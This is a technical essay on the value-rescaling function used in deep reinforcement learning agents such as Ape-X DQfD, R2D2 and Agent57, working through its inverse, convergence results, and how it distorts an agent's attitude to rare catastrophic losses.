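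Pohlen and colleagues kept the shared memory, reduced the number of copies to 128, and added recordings of a human player, as in DQfD. They also stopped clipping rewards and raised the discount factor from the usual 0.99 to 0.999, so a reward 1,000 steps away keeps more than a third of its value instead of almost none. Both changes make returns much larger, so the network needed another safeguard against large numbers.

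### The function and its inverse

Pohlen and colleagues compress values with the function

h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + εx.

The first term is a square root, shifted so that h(0) = 0. The second is a line with a small slope, ε, which is 0.01 in Ape-X DQfD. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), which describes a successor to R2D2, gives R2D2's ε as 0.001. With ε = 0.01, h turns a setback of −1 into −0.42 and a catastrophe of −1,000 into −40.6.

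Undoing h means solving a quadratic equation. If we write u for √(|x| + 1), the size of h(x) is u − 1 + ε(u² − 1). Solving for u and then using |x| = u² − 1 gives

h⁻¹(y) = sign(y)( ((√(1 + 4ε(|y| + 1 + ε)) − 1) / (2ε))² − 1 ).

Applied to −40.6, before rounding, this returns exactly −1,000. (The formula that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues print lacks the square. Anyone who copied it would get −30.6 instead of −1,000.)

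### One target, step by step

An ordinary DQN target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, r + γ max Q. In Ape-X DQfD, the network's output Q is a compressed value, so the target becomes

h(r + γ max h⁻¹(Q)).

Pohlen and colleagues define the transformed Bellman operator as the average of this expression over the rewards and next states that might follow an action.

Suppose the delivery van has a collision, with a reward of −1,000, and can then drive on. For the best action in the next state, the network's output is 10.05. The algorithm calculates the target for the action that caused the collision in four steps:

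1. Undo h: an output of 10.05 corresponds to a value of 100.
2. Discount it: 0.999 × 100 = 99.9.
3. Add the original reward: −1,000 + 99.9 = −900.1.
4. Apply h: −900.1 becomes −38.0.

If the network also predicted 10.05 for the action that caused the collision, the prediction error would be about −48. Without the rescaling, it would be about −1,000, so the rescaling makes the correction to the network much smaller.

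The first step is essential because adding the discounted output directly to the compressed reward of −40.6 would give −30.6, which corresponds to −636 on the original scale. The collision would then look much less serious than it was.

R2D2 uses the same idea over several steps. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues introduced it in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019), and its network has a memory of earlier frames. Its target is

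h(r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿh⁻¹(Q)),

where r₁ to rₙ are the next n rewards and Q is the network's output for the best action after them. (Horgan and colleagues had used the same sum of rewards in Ape-X, but with clipped rewards and without h.) If a catastrophe comes on the third step and ends the episode, a discount factor of 0.997 reduces it to −994, and h turns this into −31.5. The action taken two steps before the catastrophe receives this target in a single update.

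Value rescaling compresses only the total, so it passes the second test, which clipping and taking the logarithm of each reward both fail. Without discounting, forty setbacks in a row have a rescaled value of −5.8, while one catastrophe has a rescaled value of −40.6.

### Why the best action stays the same without chance

Pohlen and colleagues show in Proposition 3.1 that repeated updates converge to h(Q\*) in deterministic environments, where each action always leads to the same reward and next state. Q\* denotes the true values under the best policy.

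The proof starts from the ordinary Bellman equation, Q\* = r + γ max Q\*. Suppose the network has already learned h(Q\*). To calculate a target, the algorithm inverts h to recover Q\*, discounts the highest of these values, and adds the reward, which gives Q\* for the current action. It then applies h and gets h(Q\*), which the network already predicts, so there is no error to correct. Since h is strictly increasing, the action with the highest true value also has the highest compressed value, so the agent chooses it.

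That argument identifies a point where learning can stop, but it doesn't prove that learning gets there. When one round of updates follows another, the h at the end of the first cancels the h⁻¹ at the start of the second, so a hundred rounds of transformed updates amount to undoing h once, doing a hundred ordinary rounds, and applying h once at the end. Each ordinary round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates approach Q\*.

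The proposition also covers stochastic environments, but only if h multiplies its input by a positive constant. For any other h, the network learns an average of compressed targets, which can change the agent's choices under risk.

### How much smaller a catastrophe becomes

The table gives the compressed value of a certain loss for both settings of ε.

| Loss | ε = 0.01 (Ape-X DQfD) | ε = 0.001 (R2D2) |
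|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| −100 | −10.0 | −9.1 |
| −1,000 | −40.6 | −31.6 |
| −10,000 | −199 | −109 |
| −100,000 | −1,315 | −415 |
| −1,000,000 | −10,999 | −1,999 |

On the designer's scale, a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as a setback, but it is only about 96 times as large in the network's output in Ape-X DQfD and about 76 times as large in R2D2. It still takes 1,000 setbacks in a row to reach −40.6, the Ape-X DQfD output for one catastrophe, so the smaller ratio doesn't mean that the agent would trade one catastrophe for 96 setbacks.

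The linear term makes little difference to small losses and dominates very large ones. The two terms are about equal when √|x| = ε|x|, or |x| = 1/ε², which is a loss of 10,000 for ε = 0.01 and a million for ε = 0.001. Well beyond this point, a disaster ten times as bad has a compressed value almost ten times as large. In the middle column, going from −100,000 to −1,000,000 multiplies the output by 8.4, whereas the logarithm in DQfD would only add 2.3.

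A catastrophe of −1,000 is too small for the linear term to add much. The term contributes 10 of the 40.6 units of rescaled magnitude in Ape-X DQfD, and only 1 of 31.6 in R2D2. Pohlen and colleagues added it to limit the slope of the inverse, not to preserve the severity of catastrophes. Without that limit, a small change in the network's output could correspond to an arbitrarily large change in value.

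### Small gaps between large losses

The proof assumes that the network reproduces its targets exactly, which no real network does. The effect of an error depends on the slope of h, which is 1/(2√(|x| + 1)) + ε. With ε = 0.01, the slope is 0.51 at zero and 0.026 at −1,000.

Suppose the van can no longer avoid a collision, but the driver can still choose whether to scratch the bumper as well. The return is −1,000 without the scratch and −1,001 with it. After compression these differ by 0.026, so a network whose outputs are off by 0.05 will often rank them wrongly. Errors of that size would rarely make it rank a scratch alone above no loss, because those compressed returns differ by 0.42.

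An error of 0.05 in the rescaled value corresponds to an error of about 0.1 on the original scale near zero and 1.9 near −1,000. The linear term limits this growth because it keeps the slope of h from falling below ε, so with ε = 0.01 the error on the original scale can never exceed 5. With a pure square root, it would keep growing as losses grew.

An error of two units in a thousand matters little when the choice is between a collision and no collision. Returns of −900 and −1,000 are still 2.6 apart after compression. The agent also gains precision near zero, where the values of many everyday choices lie. The loss of resolution becomes a problem when every available action has a large negative value and those values differ only slightly.

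Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) describe this problem for logarithms in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*. When the return rises from 19 to 20, its logarithm rises by only 0.05, and a network needs more training to learn such small differences. They use this to explain why a logarithmic DQN does poorly in games with frequent rewards, such as *Skiing*. For the same increase in return, h with ε = 0.01 rises by 0.12, so its compression is milder but still considerable.

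Fatemi and Tavakoli also tested a remedy, a function that is logarithmic for small returns and linear for larger ones. They compared an agent using this function with the logarithmic agent and an ordinary DQN on 55 Atari games, with three runs for each of the first two and five for DQN. In many games, the new agent beat the worse of the other two and was competitive with the better one. Preserving differences between large returns seems to help, although most of these games have large gains rather than large losses.

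### A convergence guarantee the agent doesn't meet

In a deterministic environment, the updates converge for any discount factor below 1. For stochastic environments, Pohlen and colleagues proved a weaker result (Proposition A.1), but their agent does not meet its condition.

The result concerns contraction, which means that an update always brings two sets of estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor. All starting points then lead to the same final estimates. Suppose two sets of network outputs differ by at most 0.1. Undoing h can multiply this difference by up to 1/ε, which is 100. Discounting multiplies it by γ, adding the same reward leaves it unchanged, and applying h multiplies it by at most 0.51. The new difference is therefore at most 0.1 × 100 × γ × 0.51, or 5.1γ. This bound is below 0.1 only if γ is below 1/51, or about 0.02.

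The condition requires a discount factor below about 0.02, but Ape-X DQfD used 0.999. An agent with a discount factor of 0.02 would give almost no weight to rewards after the next one, so no useful agent could satisfy the condition. R2D2's smaller ε lowers the limit to about 0.002. Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge that their discount factor exceeds the limit and leave the question to future work.

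The limit is very pessimistic because it combines two worst cases that rarely occur together. The function h is steepest at zero, while its inverse is steepest at extreme values. An error can grow a lot only when a large reward nearly cancels a large value of the opposite sign. Suppose the reward is 999, the next state's value is −1,000 and γ = 0.999, so the target should be 0. If the output for the next state is −40.74 instead of −40.64, the inverse converts it to −1,003.9 and the compressed target becomes −1.25, so an error of 0.1 has grown about twelvefold. But if the reward is 0, an update multiplies any error by at most √γ, which is just under 1.

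Learning may therefore still converge above the limit, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Below the limit, the proposition guarantees that the estimates converge, but in a stochastic environment they may not converge to h(Q\*).

*General non-linear Bellman equations* (van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues, 2019) places the rescaling in a larger family of transforms. Some apply to each reward, as clipping does, and for these the standard convergence results hold as long as the transformed rewards are bounded. Others apply to the value of the next state or, like h, to the whole target. When the whole target is transformed, the contraction factor is the steepest slope of the outer function times the steepest slope of the inner one. For Ape-X DQfD that is 0.51 × 100γ, the same product as in Proposition A.1, so the more general theory gives no stronger convergence guarantee.

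They explain that replacing the Bellman equation with a different, nonlinear one changes the values it defines, and that the network's output is only "roughly" a compressed expected return. They compare this with the discount factor, which also changes the agent's goal but is accepted by researchers because the new goal is easier to learn. This comparison is only partly reassuring for someone who relies on penalties, because a discount factor shrinks distant rewards regardless of their size, while the rescaling function h reduces the weight of the largest outcomes when outcomes depend on chance.

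*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) obtained a better guarantee for logarithms by changing the algorithm, and Fatemi and Tavakoli extended the result to a broad class of functions. Their algorithm splits each update into two steps. It first undoes the compression of the current estimate and moves it part of the way towards the uncompressed target. Then it compresses the result and moves the stored estimate part of the way towards that. Lucky and unlucky outcomes therefore average out on the original scale, before compression can distort them.

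Fatemi and Tavakoli proved that an agent that stores its estimates in a table then converges to the true optimal values, even in an environment with chance. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the product of the two step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, that the slope of the function stay between two positive bounds, and that the function bend in only one direction. Since h bends one way for gains and the other way for losses, it would need separate estimates for positive and negative rewards, as the logarithmic algorithm already has. Ape-X DQfD and R2D2 do not split their updates, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

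### Results on Atari

Ape-X DQfD did at least as well as an average human on 39 of 42 Atari games, and a version with a larger network did so on 40. No earlier agent in the comparison did so on more than 32. In *Bowling*, Ape-X DQfD scored 216, well above the average human, while the original Ape-X scored 17.6.

These scores are weak evidence about the effect of rescaling alone, because Ape-X DQfD also had human recordings and a longer horizon. With 100% as the level of an average human, its median score was 339%, lower than the 421% that the original Ape-X reached with clipped rewards and almost three times as many copies playing. The larger network raised Ape-X DQfD's median to 702%. Ape-X DQfD's clearest advantage was on games where its predecessors had failed badly.

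An experiment on six games isolates the effect of the rescaling better. Pohlen and colleagues chose two games with rare rewards (*Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*), two with frequent rewards (*Ms. Pac-Man* and *Seaquest*), and two in which DQfD had done well (*Hero* and *Kangaroo*). They trained Ape-X DQfD with ordinary targets instead of rescaled ones and changed nothing else. The agent still learned stably, but its performance was "significantly worse". Pohlen and colleagues don't state how many runs they did per game, so it is hard to know how much of the difference was due to chance.

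This experiment compares the rescaling with no compression, not with clipping. Pohlen and colleagues also replaced the rescaling with PopArt, which did worse overall in 40-hour runs. When they kept the rescaling but removed a separate term that discourages updates from changing the predictions for the next state, the agent learned quickly at first and then collapsed in the middle of training. The rescaling alone was therefore not enough to make learning stable with a discount factor of 0.999.

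Kapturowski and colleagues compared the rescaling with clipping in R2D2, and the better choice depended on the game. That is plausible, since Hessel and colleagues also found that clipping made little difference once they used PopArt. For a designer who cares about accidents, the rescaling is attractive mainly because the agent still receives the original penalties, not because of any gain in average Atari score.

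### The one game with losses in the thousands

Hardly any of this evidence concerns large penalties. Random play earns a negative score in only six of the 42 games, and the only score below −100 is *Pitfall*'s −349. Random play earns a positive score in all six games of the experiment on ordinary targets. A positive total can include individual penalties, but nothing in these games resembles a catastrophe of −1,000 alongside setbacks of −1.

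*Skiing* comes closer, though it was not among the 42 games. The player has to race downhill through a series of gates, and the score is negative because it measures time. Each missed gate adds a penalty of five seconds, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues say the player receives only at the end. Their tables allow a comparison of several agents that all use h with ε = 0.001:

| Player | Score in *Skiing* |
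|---|---|
| Random play | −17,098 |
| R2D2 variant with longer training sequences | −10,784 |
| R2D2 variant with a discount factor of 0.9999 | −4,596 |
| Average human | −4,337 |
| Agent57 | −4,203 |
| R2D2 variant that chooses its discount factor | −3,851 |
| Best possible | −3,272 |

The results for Agent57 are averages over six runs and those for the R2D2 variants over three. (Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that R2D2 with a discount factor of 0.9999 surpasses the human, but their table puts it slightly behind.)

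Compressing losses of this size evidently doesn't stop an agent from learning to reduce them. The main obstacle was the short horizon. With R2D2's usual discount factor of 0.997, a penalty 1,000 steps away counts for 5% of its size, and with 0.9999 it counts for 90%. The longer horizon had drawbacks, since Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to overtake the human in *Skiing*, and R2D2 became very unstable when it used the same high discount factor in every game. A skier who misses a gate is always penalized, so *Skiing* doesn't show whether an agent would accept a small risk of an enormous loss.

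### Later agents

Agent57, the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari set, kept R2D2's rescaling. It also introduced a new way for compression to affect which action the agent chooses. One network estimates the value of the game's rewards, and a second estimates the value of a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agent57 multiplies the second network's compressed output by a weight of at most 0.3, then adds it to the first network's compressed output.

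Adding values after compressing them can change which action ranks highest. Suppose an action would lose 100 points but has a novelty value of 400. At the highest novelty weight, 0.3, the total on the original scale is −100 + 0.3 × 400 = +20, so the action is worth taking. The compressed values are −9.1 and 19.4, which give a total of −9.1 + 0.3 × 19.4 = −3.3, so the agent avoids it. In this example the distortion makes the agent more careful. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also tried undoing h before adding and found no clear difference in performance, but they measured this on ten Atari games.

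Their equation for the transformed Bellman operator differs from that of Pohlen and colleagues by placing the average over possible next states inside h. An algorithm that calculated this average would learn h of the true value even when outcomes are random. But the agent applies h to one sampled outcome at a time, and training then averages the compressed results, so in practice it behaves like the operator in Ape-X DQfD.

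The rescaling was still in use in 2026. In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) examines Disco103, a learning rule found by computer search, and finds that its value prediction uses the same h with ε = 0.001. Disco103 also limits the compressed targets to between −300 and 300, or about ±58,700 on the original scale. A catastrophe of −1,000 is well within this range, but losses of 100,000 and a million are both reduced to the same target.

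Luo also replaced h with a straight line in *Catch*, a simple game in which the player catches a falling ball. The normalised score was 0.999 with the line and 0.997 with h, so compression had no visible benefit at the game's normal reward scale.

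## How value rescaling changes choices under risk

The proof that value rescaling leaves the best action unchanged applies only to deterministic environments. It doesn't cover a penalty for a rare accident, because an accident that happens by chance once in a thousand attempts makes the outcome of every attempt uncertain. Pohlen and colleagues warn that learning may then converge to something other than h(Q\*), but they don't work out what it converges to, which a short calculation can show.

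### The utility function inside the update

Suppose learning has settled, so that the network's output for each action equals the average of its targets. The output for action *a* in state *x* then satisfies

Q(x, a) = E[h(r + γ max h⁻¹(Q(x′, a′)))],

where E averages over the rewards r and next states x′ that might follow, and max picks the best next action a′. Now write U for h⁻¹(Q), the value that the agent gets when it undoes the compression. Applying h⁻¹ to both sides gives

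U(x, a) = h⁻¹(E[h(r + γ max U(x′, a′))]).

The right-hand side is a certainty equivalent with h as the utility function. Without h, the agent would learn the plain average, E[r + γ max U]. The two values generally differ when several outcomes are possible, so an engineer who adds h to keep the network stable also changes the agent's attitude to risk.

The shape of h determines the agent's attitude to risk. The function is steepest at zero and flattens out in both directions, so each further unit of gain or loss changes h by less than the one before. This makes h concave for gains and convex for losses. Economists call an agent with a concave utility function risk averse, because it values a gamble below its average outcome, and one with a convex utility function risk seeking, because it values a gamble above its average outcome. An agent with rescaled values is therefore risk averse about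 gains and risk seeking about losses.

### Too reckless with losses

The running example involves only losses. With ε = 0.01, as in Ape-X DQfD, the setback has a compressed value of −0.424 and the catastrophe −40.64, so the agent is indifferent when *p* = 0.424/40.64, or about 0.0104. With R2D2's ε of 0.001, the break-even probability is 0.415/31.64, or about 0.0131. The correct value is 0.001, so the first agent accepts roughly ten times the risk it should, and the second roughly thirteen times. Both are still far closer to correct than the break-even probabilities from taking the logarithm of each reward (0.1) or clipping (1).

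The table shows what the agent takes a risk of losing 1,000 to be worth, after it has undone the compression.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected return | Learned value, ε = 0.01 | Learned value, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −1 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| 0.005 | −5 | −0.44 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −10 | −0.95 | −0.73 |
| 0.1 | −100 | −22 | −16 |
| 0.5 | −500 | −325 | −273 |
| 1 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

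The proof covers the last row, where the loss is certain, and the agent gets that case exactly right. The error grows as the catastrophe becomes rarer. At even odds, the agent with ε = 0.01 counts about two-thirds of the expected loss, and at one in a thousand it counts a twelfth. A designer who tests the agent only on losses that are certain to occur would miss this error.

More experience doesn't help, because these figures are already based on perfect estimates. Even if the agent sees thousands of catastrophes at the right frequency, the average of its compressed targets will still correspond to −0.95 instead of −10.

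### Too cautious with gains

Now suppose the van is about to finish a job worth 1,000. The safe action reduces the return by 1, to a certain 999. The risky action usually leaves the full 1,000, but a catastrophe reduces the return to 0. On the designer's scale, every outcome is 1,000 higher than before, so the break-even probability is still 0.001.

For the rescaled agent, h(1,000) − h(999) is 0.0258, while h(1,000) − h(0) is 40.64. It is therefore indifferent between the two actions when the probability of catastrophe is *p* = 0.0258/40.64, or about 0.0006 (0.0005 with ε = 0.001). If the probability is 0.0008, the risky action has an expected return of 999.2 and the agent should take it, but it chooses the certain 999. The penalty for the catastrophe is −1,000 in both versions of the example, so the agent's attitude to the risk changed because of the return it could expect afterwards.

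The next table varies that later return, which the agent receives whatever happens. It assumes no discounting and ε = 0.01. Without value rescaling, the agent's break-even probability would be 0.001 in every row.

| Later return | After the setback | After a lucky escape | After a catastrophe | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | −1,001 | −1,000 | −2,000 | 0.0011 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1,000 | 0.0104 |
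| 10 | 9 | 10 | −990 | 0.0038 |
| 100 | 99 | 100 | −900 | 0.0012 |
| 500 | 499 | 500 | −500 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.00099 |

The agent takes too much risk when every possible return is negative and too little when none is. The sign of the accident's own reward doesn't matter. If a gamble has both negative and positive possible returns, the agent may take too much or too little risk. In this example, it switches from too reckless to too cautious when the later return reaches about 158.

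The distortion is greatest when the agent's return is close to zero if it gambles and avoids the catastrophe. The function h is steepest near zero, so the small certain cost of the setback looks large relative to the catastrophe. Far from zero in either direction, h is nearly straight over a span of 1,000, and the agent judges the gamble almost correctly. A robot whose only rewards are penalties for accidents therefore faces the greatest distortion, even though this is a natural way to design a safety task.

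Van Hasselt and colleagues give an example of excessive caution in their paper on non-linear Bellman equations. One action leads for certain to a state worth 1. The other is a gamble that leads with probability *p* to a state worth 2/*p* and otherwise ends the episode. The gamble is worth 2 on average, so an ordinary agent always prefers it. When they replace the usual discount with a function that compresses the next state's value, the agent can prefer the certain 1 if *p* is small. At one setting, their function is the square-root part of h, so the example carries over to value rescaling. With *p* = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the gamble offers a 1% chance of a state worth 200. Its compressed value is 0.15, compared with 0.42 for the certain 1, so an agent with rescaled values also turns the gamble down.

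### The zero point is part of the reward

Adding 1,000 to every return does not change the choices of an agent that maximises the expected return, but it lowers the rescaled agent's break-even probability from 0.0104 to 0.0006.

Value rescaling also removes the guarantee, which designers rely on, that potential shaping preserves every preference between gambles. Suppose the designer sets the potential Φ to −1,000 in the state where the agent chooses and to 0 in every state that can follow. Shaping then adds 1,000 to each reward, and the agent goes from taking ten times too much risk to taking too little. Multiplying the rewards by a constant, which is also normally harmless, can change the agent's choices too. If the designer divides the rewards by 1,000, they fall in the region where the rescaling function h is almost straight, and the break-even probability drops to 0.0012.

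Udovichenko and colleagues list translation invariance among the properties of exponential utility, meaning that adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the certainty equivalent. An agent with exponential utility may be very cautious, but it is equally cautious about losing 1,000 whether it starts from zero or from a million. Someone choosing a utility function to control risk would probably want this property, which h lacks.

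Engineers may want to move the zero point to speed up learning, which makes this problem easier to run into. In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) studied an agent based on R2D2 in the game *Skiing*, where every step brings a large negative reward. A new network starts with predictions near zero, and theirs needed up to 500 million frames before its average prediction was accurate. When they started the network at a more suitable value, the agent passed human level after 2 billion frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57. They set that value with a constant inside the network, which does not change the agent's goal. An engineer could get a similar head start by adding a constant to the rewards, but with h in the target, that would change which risks the agent accepts.

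### The same gamble, learned about at different times

Because h appears in every update, the agent forms a new certainty equivalent at every step. Economists call this recursive utility. *Stochastic dynamic programming with non-linear discounting* (2020) traces the idea to Tjalling Koopmans, who generalised the standard model in which a person adds up discounted utilities. David Kreps and Evan Porteus extended it to choices under risk in 1978. In their model, the value of a gamble is the average of some function of today's payoff and tomorrow's value. The rescaled update has this form, with the function h(r + γh⁻¹(v)), where r is today's reward and v is tomorrow's compressed value.

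Kreps and Porteus wanted to describe people who care when they find out about something, even if finding out earlier doesn't let them do anything about it. An agent with rescaled values has such preferences too. Suppose the van's owner receives 1,000 at the first step and has an even chance of losing 1,000 at the second. The expected return is 500. There are two versions, with the same payments at the same times:

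- Early news: the outcome is already visible after the first step. The total is then either 0 or 1,000, and the average of h(0) and h(1,000) corresponds to 325.
- Late news: the outcome becomes visible only at the second step. Just before it, the agent faces an even chance of losing 1,000, which it values at −325. Adding the 1,000 from the first step gives 675.

If the alternative is a sure 500, the agent refuses the gamble in the first version and accepts it in the second. In the second version, the agent has already received the payment when it evaluates the loss, so the loss counts as a negative return. Its attitude to risk therefore depends on the sign of the return still to come when the random outcome occurs, including any reward on that same step. An agent that now faces only possible losses is equally reckless whether it has earned a million points or none.

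The values also depend on the length of the target. R2D2 adds up several rewards before it applies h. In this example, a two-step target would combine the payment and the loss in both versions, so both would be worth 325. Ape-X DQfD stores one-step and ten-step experiences together. If its longer targets also add up the rewards before compressing them, its network is trained towards two different values for the late-news version.

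No utility function of the final score could describe these choices, since the final scores have the same probabilities in both versions. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, explain that a step-by-step calculation agrees with a single judgement of the whole return if the certainty equivalent meets two conditions. The first is that averaging in stages gives the same result as averaging all at once, which is true of any certainty equivalent of this type. The second is that a known reward can be taken out of the gamble and added afterwards without changing the result. When rewards add up, only the exponential family of these certainty equivalents meets the second condition. The function h does not, which is why the known payment of 1,000 affected the choice.

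Even exponential utility becomes harder to optimise once there is a discount factor, according to *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023). Using a different utility function at each step fixes this, and letting the agent keep track of the rewards it has collected so far allows it to handle other utility functions, but both methods complicate the task. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) proves that when agents predict the whole distribution of returns, choosing by a risk measure at every step does not optimise that measure for the return as a whole. In its three-state example, the updates never converge.

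Economists use recursive utility deliberately. *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility* (2026) solves models whose Bellman equation contains a certainty equivalent of the next period's value, including models with the widely used Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate a person's dislike of risk from their willingness to wait. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2026), in *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming*, prove that one such model, with an exponential certainty equivalent, has exactly one solution. A certainty equivalent in a Bellman equation is therefore not a mistake in itself, but economists choose the function to match how people treat risk, whereas Pohlen and colleagues chose h because it shrinks large numbers and has a convenient inverse.

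### A resemblance to prospect theory

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a utility function that is concave for gains and convex for losses as part of prospect theory, their psychological account of how people choose between gambles. In one of their experiments, most people preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, but most preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. An agent with rescaled values makes the same two choices. With ε = 0.01, the sure loss has a compressed value of −83.8 and the gamble −81.8, so the agent gambles, although the gamble is 200 worse on average. For gains, the values are 83.8 and 81.8, so the agent takes the sure gain.

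Prospect theory and the function h differ in other ways. In prospect theory, a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, so the curve has a kink at zero and is steeper below it, whereas h has the same slope on both sides. Prospect theory also holds that people misjudge probabilities, especially by giving small ones too much weight, while h does not alter probabilities.

That second difference matters a great deal for rare catastrophes. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which most people will pay a premium of 15 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 1,000. They pay more than the expected loss of 10 because they exaggerate the small probability. The agent shares the human tendency to gamble with losses but doesn't exaggerate small probabilities, which would offset that tendency, so it would pay at most 0.95.

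Lee and colleagues use prospect theory to explain black swans, rare disasters that take everyone by surprise. They argue that a black swan can happen in an unchanging world if people both think the outcome is much less bad than it is and treat its small probability as zero. The usual explanation is that the world has changed. Lee and colleagues compare the real environment with the distorted one that a person perceives, and with the person's estimate of that distorted environment, formed from experience.

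Their main theorem is that, with enough experience, the estimate gets arbitrarily close to the distorted environment, but not to the real one. Under certain conditions, the gap between the perceived and true values stays above a fixed bound however long the experience. The bound rises with the size of the distortion and the probability of disasters. Similarly, under value rescaling, the estimate converges to −0.95 when the true value is −10.

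The comparison has limits. The theorem is about the gap between two values, which need not change any choice. If we multiply h by 25, a catastrophe counts as −1,016 instead of −40.6, which looks almost undistorted, but the agent makes the same decisions. The condition that people see the disaster as impossible also has no counterpart in value rescaling, because every catastrophe in the agent's experience lowers the average a little.

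Another of their theorems appears to contradict the running example. It says that when there is only one decision to make, the distorted environment has the same best policy as the real one. The explanation is that in their model a state and an action fix the reward. With a single step there is then no gamble, and any increasing function keeps the rewards in order. The running example has only one decision too, but chance determines its reward. (The insurance example doesn't fit their model very well. Their definition makes people underweight rare losses, and such people would decline the insurance.)

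Lee and colleagues support their hypothesis about human misperception with theorems and historical cases, such as the collapse of Lehman Brothers and the drowning of a balloonist who was testing a space suit for NASA in 1961. They describe how a distorted sense of loss could produce disasters, but they don't show that compression does so in a trained agent.

### Are the benchmarks deterministic enough?

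This arguably matters little in practice, because Atari games respond to the same inputs in the same way, so the deterministic proof should nearly apply to them.

This point is fair for *Bowling* but weak for accidents. Most people would call an environment nearly deterministic if a manoeuvre turned out the same way 995 times in 1,000. If the other five are collisions, the expected return is −5, but the agent values the manoeuvre at −0.44 and prefers it to a setback of −1. In the table of learned values, the relative error was largest for the rarest catastrophes, which also have the least effect on how deterministic the environment looks.

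Games also involve more chance than one would expect from their code. Researchers often add randomness on purpose through sticky actions, where the game ignores the agent's new action 25% of the time and repeats the previous one. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* uses this version of Atari. An agent that steers along the edge of a drop in such a game risks falling at every step.

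Hidden information has the same effect as randomness. A simulator may fix whether a pedestrian is standing behind a parked lorry, but an agent that can't see behind the lorry will find the corner safe on some occasions and fatal on others. Its network receives different targets for the same input and learns the average of the compressed targets.

Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that randomness in the agent's own policy interacts with the transform just as randomness in the environment does. A one-step target assumes the best next action, so random exploration doesn't affect it. A longer target includes the results of the actions the agent actually took. In Ape-X DQfD, the most exploratory of the agent's 128 copies acts at random on one step in ten, so about 61% of its ten-step sequences contain at least one random action after the first action. If one of those random actions drives the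 van into a wall, the collision becomes part of the target for the first action.

Finally, a network has limited capacity and treats similar states alike, so it averages over different states as well as over chance outcomes. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* notes that the step size normally mixes these two kinds of averaging. If one wet road in a hundred is icy and the network can't tell which, it learns a single compressed value for all of them. For a catastrophe of −1,000 on ice, that value again converts back to −0.95 instead of the actual average of −10, even if the outcome on each road is certain.

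### Looking for the bias in trained agents

Nobody seems to have measured this bias in a trained deep agent. The figures for the running example are calculated from the equation, and the preference reversal in van Hasselt and colleagues' paper is also a calculated result.

*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* provides the nearest measurement, using a logarithm instead of h. The agent moves along a row of 50 states, and each step has a 25% chance of going the wrong way. Reaching the left end earns 1, and there are no losses. The agent stores its estimates in a table, so none of the error comes from a neural network. When it averaged its targets only after taking the logarithm, as Ape-X DQfD and R2D2 average theirs after applying h, the error in its values never came close to zero. This confirms that the bias appears in learning as well as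 in theory. But moving left is always best in this task, so correct choices there would be little evidence of how the agent handles risky choices.

Atari scores also don't show whether value rescaling changes how an agent handles risk. Schaul and colleagues compared non-linear value transforms with other ways of handling scale on 57 games. They note that such transforms squash large errors and shift the emphasis of learning, but they measured only scores and the size of errors. One of the games, *Asterix*, contains an accidental catastrophe. Its six-digit score counter returns to zero at a million, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000, so the ideal player stops scoring just before that. Because the reset is a predictable result of scoring too much, it tests whether an agent can learn about an enormous loss but gives little evidence of whether the agent will risk one.

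One could test this directly, with little compute, by training an R2D2 agent on the running example with different probabilities of catastrophe and seeing where it switches to the safe action. The calculation predicts a switch near 0.013, while an agent without value rescaling would switch at 0.001.

A real agent's result might differ from this prediction because other parts of the agent also affect the average. For example, Ape-X DQfD replays surprising experiences more often than they happened. If it replayed each catastrophe ten times as often as each escape and didn't correct for this, its break-even probability would fall from 0.0104 to about 0.00105, and the distortion from replay would almost cancel the one from rescaling. This would be a coincidence, and a different replay setting would undo it.

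## Clipped prediction errors

DQN clips prediction errors as well as rewards, so turning off reward clipping removes only one of the two limits on how strongly the agent learns from a large penalty. A reward of −1,000 would then reach the learner unchanged, but the error it produces would still be clipped to −1.

### The Huber loss

Clipping the error is equivalent to training with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Pohlen and colleagues define the loss for a prediction error *x* as ½*x*² if |*x*| is at most 1, and |*x*| − ½ otherwise.

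A network learns by moving its prediction down the slope of the loss. The slope of ½*x*² is *x*, so an error of 0.5 pulls the prediction half as hard as an error of 1. The slope of |*x*| − ½ always has size 1, so errors of 2 and 999 pull equally hard. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the clipped error in the *Nature* version of DQN as closely related to the Huber loss, and says modern implementations usually use the Huber loss instead.

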